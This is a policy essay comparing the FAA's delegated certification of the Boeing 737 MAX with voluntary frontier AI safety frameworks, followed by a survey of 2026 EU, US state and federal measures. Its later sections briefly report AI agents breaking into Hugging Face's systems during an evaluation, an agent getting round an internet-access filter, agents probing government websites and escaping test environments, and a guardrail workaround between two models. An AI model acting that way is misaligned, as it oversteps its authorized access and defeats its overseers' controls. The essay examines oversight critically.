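# Voluntary AI safety frameworks and delegated aircraft certification: where the comparison breaks down

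## Delegated certification, voluntary AI frameworks and the warning drawn from the 737 MAX

Before a new airliner may carry passengers in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify its design. The manufacturer uses calculations, simulator sessions and test flights to show that the design meets each safety rule. Someone with legal authority then has to agree that it does, and this agreement is called a finding. Once the findings are complete, the FAA issues a type certificate, the legal permission the design needs to enter service. A changed version of an approved design needs an amended certificate. The Boeing 737-8, the first model of the 737 MAX family, got one on 8 March 2017. It was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967.

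The FAA's own engineers make only some of these findings. The agency delegates others because it has never had the staff to follow every part of the work, as the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) explains. Under delegated certification, a regulator lets a manufacturer's staff make some of the legal findings that a product meets its safety rules. The US programme for companies is Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), in which a unit inside the company makes findings on the FAA's behalf and the FAA supervises the unit. Boeing has such a unit. Boeing pays the unit's authorized representatives, who have special permission to act for the FAA when they judge whether a Boeing design complies.

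Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, do not apply for such a certificate. Several instead publish a frontier AI framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI development. In each field it sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI commits to having these safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and while the model is still in development if it reaches Critical. An internal advisory group reviews the test results, and the company's leadership decides whether the safeguards suffice. Some new laws attach duties to such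 frameworks, but OpenAI set these thresholds itself and decides whether a model has crossed them.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. The MAX had larger engines than the older 737, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some flight conditions. To compensate, Boeing added flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft carried two, and most pilots did not know the software existed.

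On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. The software forced the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft fell into the Java Sea, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS again, on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and another 157 people died, bringing the total to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so, and the grounding lasted 20 months, according to Insurance Journal (2021).

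By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87 percent of the 737 MAX certification work to Boeing, including the flight-control plans that contained MCAS, according to a trade-press account of a federal audit, Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA had at first reserved the right to review MCAS, but late in the process it handed the final approval back to Boeing, according to an earlier federal timeline summarised by Insurance Journal (2020).

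### The warning, premise by premise

Applied to AI, the story becomes an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. A firm that judges its own product has a conflict of interest.
2. The firm knows more about the product than its overseer does.
3. Commercial pressure wears oversight down.
4. Therefore self-assessment of frontier AI will fail in a similar way.

The fullest evidence on the aviation side of the comparison is in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation involving some 600,000 pages of records.

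On the conflict of interest, the committee obtained a survey that Boeing ran among its authorized representatives in 2016, when certification of the MAX was at its height. Of those who answered, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Perceptions are weak evidence, but the committee also documented four instances in which representatives failed to act in the FAA's interest. In June 2013, for example, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a "new function" might bring more certification work and more pilot training. An authorized representative agreed to the plan, and the committee found no sign that he or she told the FAA. The committee concedes that not all of the four instances broke a rule. If anything, that makes the premise more worrying, since an enforcement officer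 looking for violations would miss a conflict of interest that operates within the rules.

The FAA knew much less about MCAS than Boeing did. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and had no legal duty to. In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed over the stabilizer, the movable surface at the tail. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA for permission to delete MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after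 that crash.

Commercial pressure affected both Boeing and the FAA. Managers of Boeing's 737 MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and in 2012 the company cut 2,000 hours from one category of avionics testing to save money. Career specialists at the FAA described cases in which their own managers overruled them at Boeing's urging, including one about lightning protection on the 787. In a draft internal survey, 43 percent of the FAA safety staff who responded thought the agency delegated too much to industry.

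So the premises hold up well for Boeing, but the step to the conclusion is weaker because it depends on two claims that the list leaves out. The first is that the same conditions exist at AI developers. This is easy to grant in broad terms, since a developer earns money from a release, competes with others about to do the same, and knows its own model better than any outsider. The second is that these conditions caused the disaster, and the investigators disagree about that. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Two senior Republicans on the House committee responded to the earlier timeline in a statement carried by AJOT, a transport trade journal. They took the same fact to mean that certain assumptions behind the process needed another look. The Democratic staff thought that two crashes of a compliant aircraft in five months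 proved the system itself unsound.

The FAA also made some of the errors itself. Its officials approved the cut to the manual and granted Boeing an exception from fitting a modern crew-alerting system that might have reduced the pilots' confusion. Delegation does not explain those decisions, although Boeing's silence about the redesign helps explain the first.

Aviation's longer record is evidence against the word "will" in the conclusion. US commercial aviation deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95 percent in the 20 years before 2018, according to an FAA figure cited by the Senate Commerce Committee. The FAA was delegating certification work throughout that time. Many things made flying safer, so the figure doesn't show whether delegation helped or hurt, but it does show that giving manufacturers a role in judging their own designs doesn't routinely lead to disaster. A more defensible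 conclusion would be that self-assessment can go badly wrong while the overseer believes everything is in order.

### Two readings that carry the lesson to AI

Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* treats the 737 MAX as an example of a general problem with handing public powers to private parties. An early paper on the same problem in AI is Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Jack Clark worked at OpenAI when he co-wrote it and later co-founded Anthropic; Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar.

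Clark and Hadfield trace the failure to how the FAA supervised its delegates. Under the older system, they write, the FAA appointed individual engineers at the manufacturer, who were paid by the company but reported to the agency. Under ODA, the company's unit chooses its own people and company managers direct them, while the FAA makes spot checks. The federal audits that Clark and Hadfield collect give little reason to prefer the older system. A 2011 report found that manufacturers had appointed or kept engineers with poor records, sometimes over the objections of FAA staff. An analysis of FAA audits from 2005 to 2008 found 45 instances in which the agency had missed failures in the certification of safety systems. In fiscal year 2014, a single inspector oversaw nearly 400 people working on the FAA's behalf and reviewed nine of them.

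Clark and Hadfield infer that governments will face intense pressure to hand regulatory duties to private parties, even where lives are at stake, and that these duties should therefore go to someone other than the regulated firm. They propose that a government set the safety outcome it wants, require AI companies to buy regulatory services from competing private regulators, and regulate those regulators itself. As an example, they describe a startup spun out by Boeing or another manufacturer to guarantee that a new aircraft is safe and that typical pilots can learn to fly it within a day of study. They argue that such a firm would have had reason to test MCAS on real pilots, and that its staff would not have answered to a manager with a delivery date to meet.

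That is conjecture, and the same paper contains a good reason for caution. Credit rating agencies were independent of the banks whose securities they rated, but the banks paid them, and they gave top ratings to securities that collapsed in 2008. Clark and Hadfield blame this on a lack of government oversight, as they do in the FAA's case. Their lesson from the MAX is therefore to move the judgement out of the firm and to pay for a public overseer who can check whoever takes it over.

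Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) discuss the 737 MAX in an appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* on assessment in other industries. They say the crashes show the danger of relying on manufacturers to certify themselves, and conclude that frontier AI needs third-party audits, in which an outside body with access to non-public information checks a developer's safety claims. They favour private auditors under public supervision because, they argue, an overseer without its own technical expertise becomes a "rubber stamp", and government agencies struggle to match private salaries. They rate the best current practice in AI at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Several of them work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so have some stake in the proposal.

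Brundage and colleagues write that Boeing certified 96 percent of the aircraft's parts, while the press account of the federal audit puts Boeing's share of the certification work at 87 percent. The two figures may count different things or refer to different dates. They also write that 29 percent of Boeing's representatives feared consequences for reporting safety concerns, but the House committee's finding was about reports of undue pressure. Neither discrepancy undermines their argument. They also acknowledge that aviation's safety record is exceptional and that even strong regimes leave some risk.

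### The objection

Boeing's representatives exercised a power that belonged to the FAA, under rules that the FAA had written, and the FAA could take that power back. The term "self-certification", used by Brundage and colleagues, obscures the FAA's authority. So does Clark and Hadfield's classification of the MAX as a case of self-regulation. Elsewhere in their paper they define self-regulation by the absence of formal, accountable oversight, and by that definition Boeing was not regulating itself.

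An AI developer that follows its own framework acts only for itself. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could fault Boeing's authorized representatives for failing to represent the FAA because doing so was part of their job. An employee at an AI company who scores a model on a cyberattack test represents only the company. If the company's leadership then decides that the safeguards are good enough, it is using its own discretion under a policy it can rewrite. The 737 MAX shows how a delegate can fail a regulator, but a voluntary framework involves neither. How much this difference limits the comparison depends on what backing the Boeing employees had.

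Delegated aircraft certification relied on four things. First, statute gave the FAA authority over the certificate, and therefore over anyone who made findings on its behalf. Second, hazards, the conditions that can lead to harm, were named and graded by severity before testing began, although Boeing and the FAA both failed to treat MCAS as safety-critical. Third, official investigators worked out why aircraft crashed; in the United States this is the job of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has no power to regulate. Fourth, public accident records allowed outsiders to compare the number of failures with the number of flights. Frontier AI lacks most of these things or has only begun to build them.

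Two further differences make the lesson harder to apply to AI. Developers replace their models within months, while the basic design of the 737 has been in service for half a century, so there is less time to learn from experience with any one model. Harm from a model may also be hard to see. An airliner crash leaves wreckage, but if a model helps someone prepare an attack, there may be no evidence linking the attack to the model.

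## Who holds legal authority over a safety finding

When a Boeing employee agreed on the FAA's behalf that part of the 737 MAX met a safety rule, the agreement had legal force because Congress allows the FAA to delegate its authority. Congress first provided for private help with certification in 1938, and officials appointed the first designated engineers in 1940, according to an FAA chronology. The current legal basis dates from the Federal Aviation Act of 1958.

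### From statute to certificate

Section 44702 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Issuance of certificates*, authorizes the FAA Administrator to issue type certificates for aircraft designs and airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft. The authority to decide whether a new airliner's flight controls still work safely after one part fails, for example, starts with this section. Paragraph (d) lets the Administrator delegate the examination, testing and inspection behind a certificate, as well as the issuing of the certificate itself, to a qualified private person. The delegate works under the regulations, supervision and review that the Administrator prescribes.

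For companies, those regulations are in Part 183 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They date from the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), which expanded the tasks a company could take on and made more organizations eligible. The current text is *Organization Designation Authorization* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code. A company must show that it has the staff, facilities and experience for the work, and the FAA must need the help. The FAA must also approve in advance a procedures manual that lists the functions the company's unit may perform, the knowledge each position requires and how the company appoints members. The unit may perform only the listed functions.

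Boeing's engineers would run the tests and write the safety assessments for the flight controls, and a member of the unit would decide whether this evidence satisfies the rule. Boeing must give that person enough authority to do the job and keep other duties and interference from affecting it. The FAA can reserve some findings for itself, and no unit member may issue a certificate until the FAA has made those findings. The FAA issued the MAX's amended type certificate in its own name.

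The FAA also keeps the power to undo what a unit does. The Administrator can rescind the delegation at any time and for any reason, inspect the company's facilities and records, and reconsider a delegate's decision without waiting for a complaint. Anyone affected by the decision can also request reconsideration. If the Administrator finds the decision unreasonable or unwarranted, the law requires the Administrator to change or reverse it.

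On this basis the FAA maintains that it "has never allowed companies to police themselves or self-certify their aircraft". That is legally correct, because the finding belongs to the FAA no matter who makes it. But critics who call the process self-certification are usually asking who reviewed the evidence. If the FAA delegates a finding and never reviews it, the people who produced the evidence and the person who accepted it may all work for the same company.

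### Grounding an aircraft and withdrawing a delegation

The FAA has used its powers against Boeing several times. In January 2013, after lithium batteries on two 787s caught fire, it grounded the model for three and a half months, until Boeing decided to enclose the battery. In 2019, after the second MAX crash, the FAA took over the airworthiness approvals for new MAX aircraft, the last check on each one before delivery. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production quality problems.

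Boeing got this work back in stages, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying its planes are airworthy* (2026). From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA did the final checks in alternate weeks. In July 2026 the FAA handed the task back after Boeing and the government's inspectors issued similar findings. Few regulators get to compare a delegate's judgement with their own so directly. But the comparison covered only the inspection of finished aircraft, so it is little evidence of how well a unit would judge a new design like MCAS.

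The MAX also shows that a regulator can have the power to ground an aircraft and fail to use it. *The Roots of Boeing's 737 Max Crisis*, a New York Times investigation (Kitroeff, Gelles and Nicas, 2019), reports that FAA engineers searched their files after the Lion Air crash and found no complete analysis of MCAS. Officials still decided not to ground the aircraft and published a notice reminding pilots of existing emergency procedures. An FAA manager had the notice's only mention of MCAS removed. The agency began its first detailed review of the software in January 2019 and had not finished when the Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March.

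### How the FAA gave findings away

The FAA intended ODA for well-understood or low-risk designs, so that its own specialists could concentrate on new and safety-critical features. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent, according to inspector general figures cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

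The often-repeated figure of 96 percent appears to come from Kitroeff and colleagues, who write that by 2018 the FAA was letting Boeing certify 96 percent of "its own work". Their source was an unnamed agency official, and they do not say whether the official was counting tasks, documents or findings. The MAX had by then been certified for about a year. The figure therefore refers to Boeing's certification work in general at a later date, and Brundage and colleagues mistakenly give it as the share of the MAX's parts that Boeing certified. The inspector general produced two similar numbers, one from 2015 that appears in POGO's *How the FAA Ceded Aviation Safety Oversight to Boeing* and another that the House committee cites.

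| Share | Date | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 2015 | Design decisions that one manufacturer approved for its own aircraft | Inspector general, quoted by POGO |
| 87% (79 of 91) | November 2016 | Certification tasks on the 737 MAX that the FAA had delegated to Boeing | Inspector general, cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure |
| About 94% | 2018 | Certification activities that four US manufacturers approved for their own aircraft | FAA data in an inspector general's report, cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure |
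| 96% | By 2018 | Boeing's "own work", with no unit given | Unnamed agency official, in Kitroeff and colleagues |

These percentages don't measure how much the delegated work mattered to safety. An agency could delegate 95 percent of the tasks and still review every safety-critical one itself, or delegate only 10 percent and fail to review a feature that causes a crash. The mistake with MCAS was in choosing which tasks to delegate.

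Kitroeff and colleagues reconstruct how the FAA came to let Boeing approve the safety assessment of MCAS. Midway through the MAX's development, two of the most experienced engineers in the FAA's Boeing office left. They had a combined 50 years of experience and were responsible for flight controls, including MCAS. The FAA replaced them with an engineer who had little background in flight controls and a new hire three years out of a master's degree. In 2016, with Boeing hurrying to finish, FAA managers let the company approve a batch of safety assessments that the managers believed were low-risk, including the one for MCAS. An early Boeing review had described MCAS as software that would act only in rare, high-speed turns.

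Boeing was rebuilding MCAS at the time. The earlier version moved the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees each time it triggered, and the new one could move it by 2.5 degrees. Boeing's engineers decided the risk had not grown, and the company did not send the FAA an updated assessment, which the rules did not require. An FAA test pilot knew about the change, but his job was to evaluate how the aircraft flew. The FAA says the decision to delegate reflected its team's consensus. That may well be true, and it would mean the whole team relied on a description that was going out of date.

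Even when the FAA kept a finding for itself, its managers could side with Boeing over the agency's own engineers. Several FAA engineers worried that fragments from a shattered engine could cut the cables that control the MAX's rudder, and they wanted a second set of cables or a computerized control. Boeing resisted, and at a meeting in July 2015 the head of the FAA's Seattle office took its side, although the FAA acknowledged in a document that the aircraft did not meet the guidelines for protecting flight controls. He later gave the aircraft's safety record as one reason. In 2017, after looking into an engineer's complaint, an FAA panel warned against letting Boeing handle this kind of approval, but managers had already given Boeing the right to approve the cables.

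The FAA had warnings about Boeing well before the MAX. *Boeing had too much sway vetting its own planes, FAA was warned* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reports that in 2012 government auditors confirmed FAA staff complaints that the agency had not done enough to hold Boeing accountable, and that many employees told the auditors of retaliation for speaking up. By 2015 the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing. Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle them, and up to $24 million more if it broke the terms. One term barred the two most senior people in Boeing's ODA unit from advocating for the company. In June 2019 the Washington Post reported that Boeing had missed some of its obligations and that the FAA had not sought the extra money. Even the full penalty would have been small next to Boeing's 2018 gross profit of nearly $20 billion.

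### The independence of Boeing's unit members

Boeing chooses the members of its unit, but the FAA can veto a choice. In November 2016, the number of delegated tasks reached 79. In a survey that same month, 39 percent of Boeing's authorized representatives said they perceived undue pressure. More than 520 members of the unit took part, so if all of them answered that question, 39 percent is about 200 people. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 80 percent of those who reported pressure had experienced it more than once. In their comments, they blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of serving as both the FAA's representative and one of Boeing's own technical experts.

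When asked about the survey, Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, said that 97 percent of the employees understood how to report undue pressure. Both figures can be true, since an employee can know the procedure and still feel the pressure. The survey recorded perceptions, and nobody matched the answers to particular findings, so the 39 percent figure cannot show whether Boeing's managers changed any approvals, or how many. The committee also did not investigate any other manufacturer's unit, so there is no baseline for comparison.

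The unit's communication problems are stronger evidence. Some members raised questions about the safety of MCAS that went unanswered. Others could not communicate effectively with FAA specialists because they had to go through Boeing's management, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020). Delegates who can reach the regulator only through the firm's management are poorly placed to report the firm's problems. The inspector general similarly concluded in 2021 that Boeing's process and structure did not adequately ensure the independence of the unit's staff, as reported in AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). The FAA accepted all 14 accompanying recommendations.

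The regulations had a gap. They require an ODA holder, as a company, to tell the FAA about a possibly unsafe condition in a product only after it has issued an approval for that product. While Boeing was still designing the MAX, its authorized representatives knew of safety concerns that they had no obligation to report to the FAA, and several of them raised those concerns only inside Boeing.

Congress and the FAA have since closed part of the gap. In December 2020 Congress amended the delegation statute to limit what the FAA may delegate on large airliners. If a feature's failure could have catastrophic or hazardous results, alone or in combination with other failures, the FAA must check the underlying assumptions about how people will behave before it delegates findings about that feature or the review of its safety assessment. Routine tasks are exempt. The U.S. Code's *Approval of organization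 designation authorization unit members* also requires approval of anyone a design company selects for its unit from January 2022 onward. Later in 2022 the FAA told ODA holders to investigate every allegation of interference and report the results, and it gave unit members a way to speak to its certification officials at any time.

The new limit on delegation fits MCAS closely, because Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within seconds. But the limit would have applied only if the FAA had known how dangerous a failure could be. Boeing's test pilot had learned this in the simulator in 2012, and the company did not tell the FAA. The right to speak to the FAA directly may therefore be the more useful reform, because it gives the agency a second source of information inside the company.

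The FAA notes that Congress has also directed it, in several recent Acts, to streamline certification and delegate more. According to a critical submission on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, a 2018 law requires the agency to delegate a finding to Boeing's unit unless it can prove a need to keep that finding. If that reading is correct, the FAA must justify keeping a finding in the first place, though it can still withdraw a delegation for any reason.

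### The same decision inside an AI company

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra went through comparable stages, all inside the company. OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October 2026, but shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI chose the standard, ran the tests and decided what the results meant. On the reported facts it decided cautiously, but it would not have needed a US certificate to sell the model.

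A developer can also rewrite its own standard, as Anthropic did with its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

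A serious argument for the change is that if one developer stops while its rivals carry on, the careful developer may lose influence without making anyone much safer. Aircraft certification removes that problem because no manufacturer can overtake a rival by skipping a step that the law requires of both. An AI company that binds itself has no assurance that its rivals will do the same, so its promise is hardest to keep when competition is closest and the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

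Boeing could not have dropped a rule in this way. An ODA holder may change its procedures manual on its own only where the approved manual already permits it, and the FAA must approve any other change before it takes effect. Manufacturers do influence the rules, and Kitroeff and colleagues report that the FAA adopted the 2005 system after intense industry lobbying of Congress. But the industry had to persuade Congress and the FAA, and the change then went through public rulemaking.

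### Pauses without a regulator

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work in the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI stopped first, after some of its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold longer, restarting it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

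OpenAI ordered a broader pause in September. An agent in a training run had got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company stopped that run and said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

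These pauses compare well with the FAA's conduct in one respect. OpenAI held back a model because of its own test results, while the FAA let the MAX keep flying after 189 people had died. A company that monitors its systems closely can act before an outside body has gathered its evidence, and without having to meet a legal standard of proof.

The two companies' pauses differed in who could end them. Boeing wanted the MAX back in service long before the 20 months were up, but it could not lift the grounding without satisfying the FAA, and foreign regulators were making their own decisions about the aircraft. OpenAI decided for itself when to restart its largest run, and for the September pause the test was its own confidence. That confidence may be well founded, but a company under pressure to release a model is poorly placed to judge whether it has become confident too early. Boeing's engineers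 were sincere, as far as the evidence goes, when they wrongly decided that a stronger MCAS was no riskier.

### Unit members and embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed, among other things, that AI companies take in embedded evaluators, people from an outside organization who assess a company's work from within. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for other companies. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged that his company would match the commitment. The pledges did not by themselves put any evaluators in place, and they gave evaluators no legal authority.

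An embedded evaluator's position would be almost the reverse of an ODA unit member's. Boeing employs the unit member and controls his or her career, but the member's finding counts as the FAA's. The evaluator would work for someone else, which removes the most obvious source of the pressure that Boeing's staff reported, though not all of it if the AI company pays the evaluator's employer. The evaluator's opinion would have no official standing, so a company could release a model over the evaluator's objection unless it had promised not to, and it could later withdraw that promise, as Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause.

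The evaluators' usefulness will therefore depend on terms that are set by regulation in aviation but that AI companies must agree to. The FAA can inspect an ODA holder's records at any time and for any reason. An embedded evaluator, however, would see only what the agreement with the company allows, and Boeing's silence about the simulator test shows how much can depend on one result that stays inside the firm. An ODA unit member who faces interference can now report it directly to the FAA. An evaluator would need a comparable right to warn a government or the public without the company's consent, and some protection against being removed for doing so.

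Control over release is the hardest of these terms for a company to give up. If a required finding on an aircraft is missing, the regulator cannot lawfully issue the type certificate, and the manufacturer has to wait. An AI company could promise to wait for its evaluators, but without a law or an enforceable contract behind that promise, the company would still decide whether to keep it.

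## How far new laws give frontier AI a regulator

By December 2026 several laws imposed duties on frontier AI developers, but none of the main ones in the European Union or the United States required a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Frontier AI therefore still has no certifying regulator, though governments now regulate it in other ways. The European Commission can demand a developer's records, test its model and fine the developer, and in June 2026 the US government forced two models off the market for more than two weeks.

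### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market to keep technical documentation, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do, and publish a summary of the training material. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by organised attempts to find weaknesses. They must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) sets out. Releasing a model under an open licence doesn't remove these duties.

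The EU AI Act states the duties in general terms. A Code of Practice, written by independent experts and published by the EU in July 2025, gives companies one way to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still satisfy the Act in some other way. The FAA's advisory circulars similarly describe an acceptable way to meet a rule without making it the only one. The Code is therefore less voluntary than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was when no law backed it.

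The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, the nearest European equivalent to grounding an aircraft. Fines can reach 3 percent of annual sales.

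The Commission has so far used only the mildest of these powers. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires but the Commission lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, says formal investigations could open in December or January.

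Any such investigation will face a dispute about jurisdiction. Some lawyers argue that the Act applies only to models on the market, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On that reading, the regulator's authority begins when containment fails. Aviation law applies earlier, requiring a prototype airliner to have an experimental certificate from the FAA before its first test flight, because a crash could harm people on the ground.

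### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, publish a report when they release a new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risks and protects employees who report them. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not require an outside audit, so California depends heavily on the companies' own accounts and on whistleblowers.

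New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same pattern. It adds a dedicated office within the state's Department of Financial Services, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on verification by requiring annual audits from 2028. Independent auditors with access to a company's records will be able to check whether it kept to its published policy.

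Two other California measures deal with AI certifiers and auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers gained a defence against some injury lawsuits. Developers could still release models without certification. AB 1405, in its 2025 text, required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and gave the public a way to report their misconduct, but it did not require developers to hire an auditor.

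### Federal action without a safety statute

The US government came closest to acting as an approving authority when it used export controls, which were written for other purposes. On 12 June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban extended to Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company took both models offline for all customers. According to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the government acted after a partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, reported a way around the guardrails that separated Fable from the more dangerous Mythos. Anthropic replied that the workarounds were simple and that other companies' public models had similar ones.

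The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that in return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity. Also in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, and OpenAI complied.

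This episode is an exception to the claim that nobody can stop a frontier model. The government acted within a week of Fable's public release, whereas the FAA took more than four months after the Lion Air crash to ground the MAX. But the government had published no safety standard that Fable had failed, and the directive did not specify the government's security concerns, according to Anthropic's statement in Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. Other developers could therefore learn little from the case about what to test. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts", which would be closer to the FAA's procedure.

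An executive order signed about ten days before the ban had set up federal vetting of advanced models for up to a month before release, but developers could decline to take part. The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, agreeing to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. According to the Associated Press, he also described it as an agreement to "self-police", which the FAA insists it has never let Boeing do.

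### The bills before Congress

The fullest federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks. As introduced, the bill sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years (US House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A large developer, defined as one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would have to publish and follow a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor could have no financial stake in the developer, and its pay could not depend on its findings.

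The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. Developers in this tier would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body that the Under Secretary licenses. The organization would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, and could see unredacted records. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

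The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and defying it could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. The government would have had to renew such an order about six times to keep the MAX grounded for as long as the FAA did. The time limits protect developers from a shutdown based on weak evidence, a reasonable concern after June, but they also mean that a model goes back into use unless the secretary renews the order.

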